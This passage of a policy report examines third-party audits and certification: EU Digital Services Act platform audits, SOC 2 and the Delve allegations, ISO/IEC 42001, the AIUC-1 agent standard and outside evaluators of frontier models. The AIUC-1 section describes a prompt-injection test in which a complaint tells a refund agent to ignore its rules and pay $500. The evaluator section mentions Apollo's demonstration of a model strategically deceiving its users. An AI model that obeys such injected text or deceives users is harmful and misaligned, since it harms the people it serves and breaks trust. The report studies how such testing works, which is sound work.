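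In 2024 the Big Four did 17 of the 19 audits (89 per cent), and EY alone did 53 per cent. On the concentration index that GAO used for accounting firms, the market scored about 3,500, compared with 2,500 for a market split equally among four firms. But Google accounts for five of the reports, and Meta and Microsoft for two each. Only 13 companies hired an auditor, and 11 of them chose a Big Four firm. The index falls to about 2,700 if it is based on companies instead of reports.

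In 2025, EY, Deloitte and KPMG produced 16 of the 23 published reports, and the table does not list the auditors of four others. The Big Four's share was therefore between 70 and 87 per cent. The share for 2026 cannot be calculated because too few of that year's auditors are known.

### The opinions

The best counts of the audit opinions are in two reports by the Dutch branch of KPMG, *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) and *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The branch belongs to the same network as one of the auditors.

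| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Conclusions on single duties** | | |
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| **Overall opinions** | | |
| Positive | 0 | 1 |
| Positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Negative | 16 | 19 |
| No opinion | 2 | 2 |

Most platforms failed overall because one negative conclusion was generally enough to make the whole opinion negative. If a platform had 60 duties and an independent 6 per cent chance of failing each, it would fail at least one about 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.94^60). The overall opinion is therefore of little use for telling which platforms comply less well.

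The percentages for single duties exclude duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. The 2024 and 2025 figures also cover different sets of platforms. FTI gave X negative conclusions in 2024, while BDO, an accounting firm smaller than the Big Four, gave it none in 2025, so a little of the improvement may come from the change of auditor.

Some results changed sharply between 2024 and 2025. The share of negative conclusions on recommendation systems fell from between 13 and 25 per cent, depending on the duty, to zero. The share on telling people what the platform had decided about their reports of illegal content rose from 15 to 43 per cent. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024 and had the highest share of them in 2025, with the same auditor. However, its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion for every duty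 within the article, so one negative opinion could raise Wikipedia's share considerably.

Auditors could describe the same facts differently. In 2024 the Commission had not yet published its list of bodies for settling disputes out of court, so nobody could test whether platforms were working with them. Zalando's auditor declined to give an opinion on the duty to work with these bodies. According to KPMG, other auditors left the duty out of the audit or gave a positive conclusion because the platform had prepared as far as it could.

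### How two auditors tested risk assessments

The difference between auditors is clearest in how EY and FTI examined systemic risk in 2024. EY inspected the criteria YouTube used to score its risks and YouTube's reasons for the probability and severity it gave each one. It also found that the recommendation system's documentation and code matched YouTube's public description of the main factors. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found no sign that EY had questioned the scoring criteria or assessed the risks itself.

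If a platform says its algorithm is unlikely to show teenagers videos about self-harm, an auditor working this way would check that the platform has a scale for "unlikely" and has written down its reasons. The auditor would not need to test the claim by, for example, opening a hundred accounts as fourteen-year-olds and counting the self-harm videos they were shown.

EY gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms because, it wrote, they might contain their programmers' biases or not work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. Holznagel objects that these doubts are a reason to test the algorithms. According to the DSA's preamble, auditors should be able to do so, and the platforms have to give them the data.

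FTI looked for risks that X had failed to consider and found gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommendation systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X said it had assessed the data risks separately, but did not produce the assessment. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X left more borderline posts up but showed them to fewer people. X counted this only as a safeguard, but FTI expected it to also consider whether leaving the posts up might add to the risk. FTI gave X negative conclusions on both assessing and reducing systemic risks. No other platform received a negative conclusion on these duties that year.

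This comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the auditors, because X may have done worse than YouTube. Albert also points out that FTI's criticisms were mostly about procedure. But FTI, unlike EY, said what was missing from its client's assessment, and X could have acted on that.

### The critics and the auditors' defence

Holznagel argues that auditors failed to interpret the law when checking compliance with it. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report left Meta to define ambiguous terms. For instance, platforms must suspend users who "frequently" post illegal content, which Meta defined as at least seven times in a year. EY did not say whether this was too lenient. If auditors accept such definitions, they check whether a platform complies with its own reading of the law.

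Holznagel also found little sign of practical testing. To check that Facebook met its duty to confirm receipt of reports of illegal content, EY inspected "a submission" and saw that a confirmation arrived. An auditor could instead send many reports and record what happened to them, as he says testers did under an earlier German law.

Differences in how auditors read the law don't always affect their verdicts. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight audits of platforms' duty to let influencers declare that a post is commercial. The auditors seemed to understand the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour, but all eight audits found compliance. *Beyond Self-Reporting*, a legal study of all 19 reports from 2024, describes significant difficulties in verifying what platforms disclose.

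The auditors reply that they had no settled benchmarks. Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes* says that platforms interpreted the same terms differently, so their benchmarks varied significantly. KPMG adds that many benchmarks were too ambiguous to test and that platforms had had little time to prepare.

This defence is good for the duty to reduce systemic risks. Nobody has established how much a recommendation algorithm may harm public debate before the measures against that harm stop being "reasonable, proportionate and effective", so two careful auditors could easily disagree. The defence is much weaker for simpler duties, such as offering a feed that doesn't rely on a profile of the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting after users chose it. An auditor could check this by choosing the option, closing the app and opening it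 again, but EY did not mention the problem in its reports.

Holznagel accepts that auditors who interpreted the law themselves would sometimes disagree, as courts do, and thinks these disagreements would help a consensus form. I think he underestimates the problem that auditors, unlike courts, compete for clients. A platform can choose the auditor whose interpretation suits it, and the public sees only the audit the platform bought. His proposal would work better if the Commission chose between conflicting interpretations each year.

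### Silence during investigations

Auditors also declined to judge duties that the Commission was investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 duties for Facebook in 2024, including the main ones on systemic risk. AliExpress, Instagram and TikTok also received no opinion on those risk duties.

The European Contact Group is an association of large accounting firms that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. It advised auditors to hold back in many cases where the Commission was investigating a duty, because the Commission might have important evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if they passed a platform that the Commission later found in breach. Holznagel finds nothing in the Act that allows auditors to skip a duty. FTI did audit the duties under investigation at X.

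The accountants' reason for withholding a conclusion would apply to any audit, since an auditor can never rule out that somebody else has better evidence. An auditor can state what it examined and found, and the Commission can still reach a different conclusion. Currently, readers of the audit reports learn least about the duties that most concern the regulator.

### Did later audits converge?

The reports came to look more alike. Most of the 2025 reports had a table of conclusions for every duty, which the 2024 reports lacked. BDO's report on X (X, 2025) runs to 86 pages, while FTI's ran to about 350. In 2025 and 2026, auditors again withheld opinions in areas under investigation. In the 2026 reports, KPMG withheld an opinion on TikTok's protection of minors, and Deloitte excluded seven potential risks at Shein.

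The tests did not converge as much. KPMG found in 2025 that auditors still tested the protection of minors in different ways. Some checked whether the platform's own procedures worked, some tested the results directly and others did both. Auditors also responded differently to the large number of ongoing investigations. X's auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of them, although none of its individual conclusions was negative, while the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

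The Commission's July 2025 guidelines are becoming a common benchmark for child safety. Under these guidelines, for example, asking users to state their own age is not enough. Most companies compared their practices with the guidelines in 2026, according to Scott and Jahangir. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that audits now also cover voluntary codes of conduct on hate speech and disinformation, the latter since the 2025–26 cycle.

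It is harder to tell whether platforms became safer. KPMG judged that their risk assessment systems matured in 2025. Liberties, a civil liberties group, compared the 2024 and 2025 risk assessments and found no meaningful progress in how platforms described and addressed threats to elections and civic debate. Both may be right, because a platform can document its process better without finding new risks. Several companies also changed how they scored risks in 2026, which makes the years harder to compare.

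### Changing auditors after a bad opinion

X rejected FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, saying that the law was uncertain and that the Commission might reach different conclusions. It then hired BDO, which withheld its opinion on duties under investigation. Albert reads this as X replacing an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. The Act allows a platform to change auditors, and some other EU rules require it. Still, the accountants' guidance was public, so X could have predicted that BDO would withhold its opinion.

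At least 14 of the 16 platforms that received a negative overall opinion in 2024 kept their auditors, although those opinions rarely included a negative conclusion on systemic risk. Pornhub kept FTI after a negative conclusion on protecting minors. AliExpress moved from KPMG, which had withheld its opinion on the main risk duties. By 2026 its auditor was FTI, which wrote that the company had "not demonstrated that its mitigation measures were sufficiently effective" against illegal and unsafe goods. FTI therefore lost one client because of its criticism, but not all of its clients.

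### Fines without audits

The Commission may consider audit results when it supervises platforms, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) lists the three fines the Commission had imposed under the DSA by July 2026: €120 million on X, €200 million on Temu and €550 million on AliExpress. No published account of these cases attributes a finding to an audit.

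For X, the Commission relied on the company's internal documents and on evidence from civil society groups (Alaphilippe, 2026, *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*). It calculated, for example, that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application for verified status. Fabbri (2026) goes through the decision in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. The investigation began in December 2023, three months before FTI started its audit, so the audit can't have prompted it. For AliExpress, the Commission ran its own tests and found that the site recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk*). Temu had published no audit report by December 2025, five months before its fine.

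The Commission keeps most of its evidence secret, so audits may have helped in ways outsiders can't see. Its officials could also use audits to decide what to ask a platform. But the AliExpress case shows what a regulator can learn by testing a recommendation system, which EY, KPMG and Deloitte had all declined to vouch for. X argued that the Commission needed to issue more guidelines first, but the Commission replied that the law was already enforceable.

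### What the deadline did to the choice of auditor

The Commission adopted its regulation on audits in October 2023, after the first audited period had begun that August. FTI Consulting worked on its audit of X from 17 March to 26 August 2024, according to its *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024). An auditor therefore had a few months to find enough qualified staff, clear any conflicts of interest and test dozens of duties at a company with millions of users. The Commission could also later contradict its findings.

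Large accounting firms could do these audits at short notice. Many already worked for the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*. They also had a ready-made procedure in ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than past accounts. It covers how to plan the work, gather evidence and word a conclusion, but not what makes an algorithm safe. All 17 of the accounting firms' reports in 2024 used it, while those by FTI and Holistic AI did not. Most auditors followed a model report from the European Contact Group. The accounting firms thus wrote the rule about staying silent and much of the common format before anybody had agreed on the tests.

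The deadline alone can't explain why DSA audits were concentrated in a few firms, because New York's law also had a deadline and its audits were spread more evenly. A New York audit is mostly a calculation, and a mistake is unlikely to cost the client much. A DSA audit is far larger, and a platform that could be fined hundreds of millions has good reason to hire a firm that regulators already know. There were also only 13 clients in the first year, which left little work for new firms.

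Liability affected the auditors as well as their clients. The models in which large auditors are more honest assume that an auditor must give a verdict. Under the DSA, a cautious firm could protect itself by declining to give one. The larger firms did this, but FTI, a smaller competitor in this market, did not.

Most platforms that chose an accounting firm in 2024 kept it, which gives those firms an advantage as more services come under the rules. According to Peers, the Commission designated Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026, classing ChatGPT as a search engine. OpenAI will therefore have to hire a DSA auditor for ChatGPT, but the firms with the most experience of these audits have so far declined to give assurance on algorithms.

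## Certificates for business AI

The largest platforms buy audits because a law requires them. Companies that sell AI software to other businesses mostly buy them because a customer's purchasing department asks for a certificate, or because they want insurance. In this market auditors compete to supply a document that buyers will accept. Information security has worked this way for years, and many of the firms that now certify AI gained their experience there.

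### The report that purchasing departments ask for

A bank with two hundred software suppliers can't inspect each of them, so it sends out a questionnaire. In the United States, one of the questions is usually whether the supplier has a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. SOC 2 follows rules written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and only a licensed accounting firm may sign the report, as *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* explains.

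The supplier first describes its system and the controls that protect it. The AICPA's criteria set goals, such as keeping unauthorized people out of the system, and the supplier decides how to meet them. It might write that it closes a departing employee's account within 24 hours. The accountant then samples employees who left during the past year and compares each leaving date with the log of when the account was closed. The accountant reports an exception if the supplier promised 24 hours and took 30, but not if it promised a week and took six days.

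Samples can also miss problems. Suppose a large supplier closes one account in twenty late. A random sample of 25 closures will include no late ones about 28 per cent of the time (0.95^25), and the accountant will correctly report no exceptions in the sample. The fuller kind of SOC 2 report lists each test and its result, so a reader can see how much the accountant checked.

Few readers examine these reports carefully. Clarence Chio, head of Coverbase, writes that once a supplier hands over its report, "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on". Chio has an interest in saying so, because Coverbase sells to purchasing teams. Mondaq's legal commentary *The Delve Scandal* also notes that organisations may accept the reports without looking at their scope or method.

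To meet this demand, software companies sell programs that collect evidence for the accountant, remind staff to finish their security training and supply template policies. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, an investor research report, puts the yearly revenue of the largest company, Vanta, at about $220 million when it raised money in 2025, against $98 million for Drata and $9 million for Oneleet. These companies don't sign reports, but many introduce their customers to accountants who do. In *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*, the accounting firm Boulay advertises that it does not depend on any such platform for new clients, which suggests that some of its rivals do. An accountant who depends on a platform for clients has to please the platform as well as the client.

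### The accusations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused one of these software companies, Delve, of selling false compliance. Delve was founded in 2023 and raised $32 million in July 2025 at a valuation of $300 million. It said it had more than 1,700 customers.

DeepDelver (2026) writes in *Delve* as an employee of one of Delve's customers, working with people from several others. In December 2025 a few hundred customers had received an email saying that Delve had exposed their audit reports through a public spreadsheet, and that the reports were fraudulent. DeepDelver alleges that Delve's platform produced the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence, and that the audit firms then signed with little or no checking. DeepDelver estimates that two firms handled more than 99 per cent of Delve's customers over six months. DeepDelver also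 alleges that the platform offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and a public "trust page" listing security measures before the customer had done any work. Sacra puts the number of nearly identical reports at 493.

The post also describes how the writer's company behaved as a customer. Delve first asked for $15,000. When the company mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000, including a second certificate and a 200-hour penetration test (an attempt to break into the customer's systems). Even if the whole $6,000 went to the penetration test, that would be $30 an hour, with nothing left for an audit. The company still signed, and then adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them, although this meant it would "technically be lying" to anyone who read them.

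Delve denied the central charges in *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said that it does not issue reports, that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and form the opinions, and that customers may bring their own auditor or take one from Delve's network. It also said that the shared wording comes from fixed sets of controls that all such platforms use, and that the pre-written minutes were templates for customers to correct. About two weeks later its chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. He announced that Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, would pay for new audits, and had stopped all automation that touched the auditors' work. He also said the evidence pointed to a targeted cyberattack, in which somebody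 bought Delve's product under false pretences to steal data, and that the posts mixed fabricated claims with material taken out of context.

*SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* treats the allegations as specific enough to take seriously but unverified, which still seems the fairest description. But one weakness doesn't depend on the anonymous evidence. By Delve's own account, customers receive a draft report to edit before the licensed auditors test the controls. Delve can also remove auditors from its network, so it has been choosing who gets the work. Even if every auditor was honest, this arrangement gave them reasons to be quick and agreeable.

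The buyers who had accepted the reports seem not to have noticed anything wrong. Each saw only one supplier's report, which looked normal on its own. The resemblance became apparent only after a leak let somebody compare several hundred reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

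According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, customers including Lovable and Wispr Flow announced moves to rival platforms. Sacra expects the affair to help established companies such as Vanta, as buyers become wary of cheap and fast reports. If so, the scandal will concentrate the software side of the trade without changing how anyone tests a control. Before the scandal, the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, had carried a warning that promises of "fast and easy" reports threatened the credibility of the whole system. It has since reported that the institute is proposing to update the SOC 2 criteria.

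### A certificate for the way a company manages AI

A SOC 2 report on a company that sells a chatbot covers who can log in to its servers, and need not cover the chatbot's answers. The certificate that AI companies most often add is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in late 2023. It certifies an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to decide what AI to build or use and to handle problems.

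To certify a company whose chatbot handles refunds, a certifier reads the company's documents and then visits to see whether staff follow them. It asks who is responsible for the chatbot, whether the company has written down the risk that the chatbot promises refunds customers aren't owed, and what happened to the last ten complaints. It may ask to see records of the company's own tests. The certifier isn't required to type a question into the chatbot. A company with thorough paperwork and a poor chatbot can therefore pass, provided it records the poor results and has a plan for them.

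Several people who do this work think the certificate shows too little. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, draws on interviews with 15 specialists in AI assurance, model evaluation and standards. A common complaint was that the standard covers whether a process exists but not how good it is. One auditor said that a company could meet some of the criteria by doing very little or an enormous amount, and "if I could build a Walmart between the two, then it's not really useful". Others found the standard so general that two certifiers in the same industry might read it differently.

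The standard still has some merit. The model behind the refund chatbot may change next month, making a test of the old one out of date, but the routine for testing each new version should survive the change. The standard also gives a buyer the name of a responsible person, which many companies could not have supplied before. But certification supports a claim about the company, and a purchasing officer who sees "ISO certified" beside a product's name will probably read it as a claim about the product.

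### Rules for the certifiers, nineteen months later

An ISO certificate is credible partly because a national body, in Britain the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), has accredited the certifier. To accredit certifiers of AI management, UKAS needed a document defining the competence they must have, and none existed when certifiers began selling certificates.

ISO/IEC 42006, published on 7 July 2025, sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know (ISO, 2025). The British Standards Institution (BSI), which publishes the British edition, had already certified companies by then, including KPMG Australia. In its announcement, a BSI director warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers and "radically different levels of assessment" (BSI, 2025). BSI also said that hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance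 and that AI developers provided many of these services, which raised doubts about independence.

BSI has a commercial interest in that warning. It helps write the standards and sells both copies of them and certification against them, so a rule that favours accredited certifiers favours BSI, which now advertises accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from British, Dutch and American bodies. The warning may still be right. In September 2025, nearly two years after the standard was published, UKAS was still piloting its accreditation for it, so for much of that time a British buyer could not tell whether a certificate came from a careful audit. In the United States, the security auditor Schellman was the first certifier to gain accreditation for the standard.

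The new standard makes certifiers more alike in training and conduct. They certify the management system, so the standard doesn't give them a test to run on the AI.

### AIUC-1 and the insurer that wrote it

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that combines certificates with insurance, tries to close that gap for AI agents, programs that take actions such as issuing a refund or changing a booking. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, and its founders had worked at Anthropic, McKinsey and the safety groups METR and the Center for AI Safety. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than fifty controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and effects on society.

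An AI company that wants the certificate first decides which of its agents to submit. AIUC's staff compare the company's documents and safeguards with the standard and help the company fill the gaps, a process that Schellman says takes most clients four to eight weeks. According to the Californian accounting firm Sensiba (2026), an outside auditor then reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs. AIUC runs the technical tests itself by sending the agent thousands of hostile prompts. After certification, AIUC repeats these tests every quarter, and an outside auditor repeats the review every year.

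A typical hostile prompt exploits the fact that an agent reads text written by strangers. A tester might send the refund agent a complaint with a line near the bottom telling it to ignore its rules and pay the sender $500, then check whether the agent pays. Specialists call this attack prompt injection, and neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 42001 requires anyone to check for it.

Thousands of test prompts can reveal a lot about a frequent fault. If 3,000 attacks of one kind all fail, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such attacks would succeed (1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95). This assumes that future attackers will write the same sort of messages as the tester. Real attackers drop whatever fails and try something else, so the true risk may be higher than this estimate.

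AIUC is also unusual in who oversees its auditors.

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | Controls the company has described | The company's management of AI | A particular agent and the controls around it |
| Must someone outside the company test the AI? | No | No | Yes, AIUC |
| Who wrote the criteria | AICPA | International standards bodies | AIUC, with outside contributors |
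| Who audits | A licensed accounting firm | A certification body | An auditor accredited by AIUC |
| Who checks the auditor | AICPA and state licensing boards | National accreditation bodies | AIUC |

In each case the company that wants the certificate chooses and pays the auditor. AIUC watches auditors work before it fully accredits them. Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026, then audited Cresta, which makes AI for customer service, while AIUC observed. Sensiba announced its full accreditation in November. Observing an audit is a more direct check than reading an auditor's paperwork, but no outside body checks AIUC.

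In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. He compares this to the period before 2008, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. AIUC-1 also doesn't define "AI agent", so a company can submit its lowest-risk agent. For some controls, mainly those on safety and effects on society, a company may only need to provide documents.

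AIUC's founders answer that the insurance keeps them honest, because they lose money when a certified agent causes damage. As with Hartford's boilers, how well this works depends on the size of the policy. Suppose AIUC earns $100,000 in fees and premiums by passing a doubtful agent. If the policy pays at most $1 million, leniency loses money only if it raises the chance of a full claim by more than ten percentage points. With a $10 million policy, the threshold is one point. If the client takes the certificate without insurance, AIUC risks only its reputation. The incentive also weakens as AIUC passes more of its risk on to other insurers.

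The standard has support from people who will rely on it. Sensiba says that AIUC developed it with the research organisation MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory, and that more than 250 heads of security and other security leaders back it. Schellman had earlier reported more than 60. Purchasing departments that helped to write the criteria have some reason to ask for the certificate and to complain if it proves worthless, much as fire insurers had with Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Zeltser thinks the clearest reason for a company to get AIUC-1 for now is that its customers want it.

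AIUC updates the standard every quarter to keep up with new kinds of attack. As a result, two agents certified nine months apart may have met different requirements, and a buyer comparing their certificates would need to know when each was issued and under which version of the standard.

So far the certificates have gone to companies that sell to cautious customers. In May, Fieldguide (2026) announced an AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents that accounting firms use in their own audits. It called AIUC-1 "the world's reference standard", though the document was less than a year old. Schellman did the certification audit.

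The AICPA could give the scheme an outside check. Sensiba reports that the AICPA recently announced a collaboration with AIUC, though Sensiba still calls AIUC the accrediting body. Separately, AICPA (2026) said in February that its Auditing Standards Board would seek comments on new baseline rules for assurance work, partly to cover emerging areas.

### Five hundred firms, few of them auditors

Britain has the best count of this trade, though the figures need careful reading. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the country's AI assurance market at 524 companies employing 12,500 people. Their gross value added, roughly their sales minus what they buy from other firms, was £1.01 billion in 2024. The average company is therefore small, with about 24 employees and £1.9 million in gross value added.

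Most of the 524 are not auditors in this report's sense. The roadmap says third-party providers are a relatively small part of the market, and Groves and her co-authors cite a figure of about 80 specialised AI assurance companies. The rest sell tools, advice or assurance alongside other things. The government says the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to adopting AI come down, which would require it to grow by about 30 per cent a year for eleven years.

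AI assurance providers interviewed for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), a report by a group of British regulators called the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, said there was no universally agreed definition of AI assurance. Their services ranged from light advice to an examination of every stage of a system's life. Larger providers were more likely to offer full technical audits, while smaller ones often reviewed a client's governance without examining the system itself. Many also offered to fix the problems they found, which gives them a reason to find problems they can fix and makes them reluctant to find fault with their own fixes in later audits.

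Most providers said clients came to them mainly to protect their reputations, but that foreign laws such as the EU's AI Act were becoming more important. Providers had trouble getting access to clients' systems and data, especially when the client had bought its AI from another company. To get access, some lent staff to the client or had it written into the purchase contract. Small providers lacked staff, and large ones lacked specialists in subjects such as facial recognition.

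BSI's survey of 8,911 working people in eight countries suggests that demand will last. Among senior leaders, 63 per cent said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. The question doesn't specify a validation method, and most buyers probably have no view on which one to use.

### Certify the people, the audits or the firms?

The government's roadmap says the quality of what these companies sell is "currently unclear". People who assure AI can get training certificates, but no organisation accredited by UKAS issues any of them. The roadmap therefore considers three ways to tell good auditors from bad.

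The government could certify audit procedures, so that an auditor who tests hiring software for bias would get a quality mark for that test. This form of certification comes closest to an agreed method. The roadmap cites BSI, which bases its service for testing algorithms and datasets on published technical standards. But it warns that certifying procedures now could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make auditors slower to improve their methods. Certification might also shut out small firms. In computer security, approval under the Common Criteria scheme takes six months to a year on average, and a 2021 survey found that many firms avoided the scheme because of its cost.

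Accrediting firms, as UKAS does for ISO certifiers, would give buyers a list to choose from. But accreditors need standards to assess firms against, and there are too few for most kinds of AI assurance.

The government chose to start with the people who provide assurance. It plans a consortium that will write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills assurers need and map the information auditors should be able to see. Professional certification or registration is to follow. Auditing may come first because it is more mature than the rest of the field. A separate £11 million fund is to pay for new methods of assurance. British accountants also organised their profession before they agreed on methods.

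Nearly all the people Groves and colleagues interviewed for *Going pro?* favoured some form of certification or accreditation, but they disagreed on who should run it, and many suggested their own organisations. Several bodies already certify people, including BABL AI, which also audits hiring software in New York, and the nonprofit ForHumanity. When the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors started, one of its founders told the IAPP, a body for privacy professionals, that the association hoped eventually to investigate members who broke its rules. An interviewee with a stake in certification said that some certificates "just look nice" while others show real ability, and that it is hard to tell them apart. Buyers who use certificates to choose an auditor would then have to judge the certificates first.

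The study also raises the possibility that a certificate might come to mark its holder as a beginner, because experienced auditors already have clients and little reason to sit an exam. Skills also date quickly. One practitioner said that methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models, so somebody certified on chatbots would still have most of the job to learn. Groves and her co-authors recommend separate tracks for different specialisms and describe certification as no "silver bullet". Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and most of the interviewees sell or certify assurance, but even people who might profit from certification had many doubts about it.

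Unlike the alternatives, certifying people can begin before anyone agrees on a test. Because it doesn't require an agreed test, it does little to make verdicts consistent. One certified auditor could test the refund agent with 25 hostile prompts and another with 3,000, and both would have followed the code of ethics. The examiners must also decide what a competent auditor knows, which brings back some of the disagreement about methods.

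### Who is gaining ground

The four largest accounting firms are entering the market, as EY and KPMG said in 2024 they would. BSI wrote in July 2025 that the four were understood to be launching AI audit programmes. That month the accountants' institutes of Canada and the United States published a joint paper arguing for accountants' role in AI assurance. CPA Canada's announcement of the paper, *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), gave PwC as an example of a firm already doing such work.

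The Big Four accounting firms don't dominate the certification of business AI as they do audits of large platforms. The auditors named so far for AIUC-1 are Schellman, a security specialist; BSI; and Sensiba, one of the hundred largest American accounting firms. All three already sold other security or management certificates, which gives them an advantage over newcomers. Sensiba points out that a client can pursue several AI certificates in parallel because their controls overlap. Suppose an AI audit takes 150 hours, 50 of them spent gathering evidence that the client's SOC 2 auditor already has. The SOC 2 auditor can do the job in 100 hours, while a start-up that knows more about AI but has never worked with the client needs all 150.

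Larger companies have meanwhile bought several start-ups that make tools for testing and attacking AI systems:

| Announced | Buyer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence |
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI |
| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI |
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo |

The first four buyers sell network or security products. They may bring a start-up's tests to thousands of customers, and a test that many companies use can become a common method without a committee agreeing on it, as UL's tests did. But a customer may then buy both a defence and the test of it from the same supplier, so the test no longer counts as a third party's. Promptfoo's case is more delicate because developers use its software to compare models from rival companies, and one of those companies is now its buyer. Its main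 tool is open source, so outsiders can at least read how it scores the answers.

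## Outside evaluators of the most advanced models

Companies that sell AI to other businesses usually buy a certificate because a customer wants one. Frontier developers, which make the most capable general-purpose models, had no such customer, but they invited a few small research groups to test their models. These groups could not have studied unreleased models any other way, so money matters less to them than it did to Gujarat's pollution auditors, and access matters more. A developer that pays an evaluator nothing can still decide which models the evaluator sees, how long it can test them and what it may publish.

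### How the groups got in

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began in 2022 as a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, led by Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI. Her team tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can finish without help.

Apollo Research started in May 2023 and looks for models that deceive the people they work for. For the British government's AI Safety Summit that year, it built a demonstration in which a model strategically deceived its users under pressure (Apollo Research, 2024). Transluce, the nonprofit laboratory that varied who seemed to be asking a model for help, builds tools for examining models. Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

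In 2024 OpenAI brought in METR and Apollo to evaluate GPT-4o after it had released the text version, according to the *GPT-4o system card*, its report on the model's safety tests. By 2025 it was giving METR, Apollo and a third group, Pattern Labs, early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch, as it reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Apollo was still evaluating OpenAI's models in July 2026, when it compared GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier models for signs of deception and sabotage (Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the findings).

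Other evaluators work largely without such invitations. Vals AI, a company that ranks models on tasks including legal and financial work, can run many of its tests with the access any paying customer has. It doesn't need developers' permission to publish those results, but it can't test models that developers use only internally.

### What the contracts allowed in 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside testers. Evaluators had to submit their work to OpenAI for written approval before publishing it. OpenAI said it checked for confidential information and factual errors.

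Under one extract, anything an evaluator learned from an unreleased version of a model was OpenAI's confidential information. If the evaluator found that an early version hid its mistakes, and OpenAI trained the fault away before launch, the evaluator could not disclose the fault unless OpenAI agreed in writing. It could publish what it found in the released version, with approval. Another extract ended the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets. One extract also made the contract's terms confidential, so an evaluator could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to.

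OpenAI offered all its outside assessors payment in money or free use of its models, and said that no payment depended on the result, but some declined. By then, METR's policy was to refuse payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepted free access and computing credits.

Outsiders sometimes reviewed OpenAI's method instead of applying their own. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the procedure and the results. It changed some tests in response and explained why it rejected other suggestions. This may be an efficient way to improve a method, but the developer still designs it.

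### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that developers usually granted non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public. Developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Readers often could not tell under what conditions a test took place, or whether anyone had softened or withheld a bad finding.

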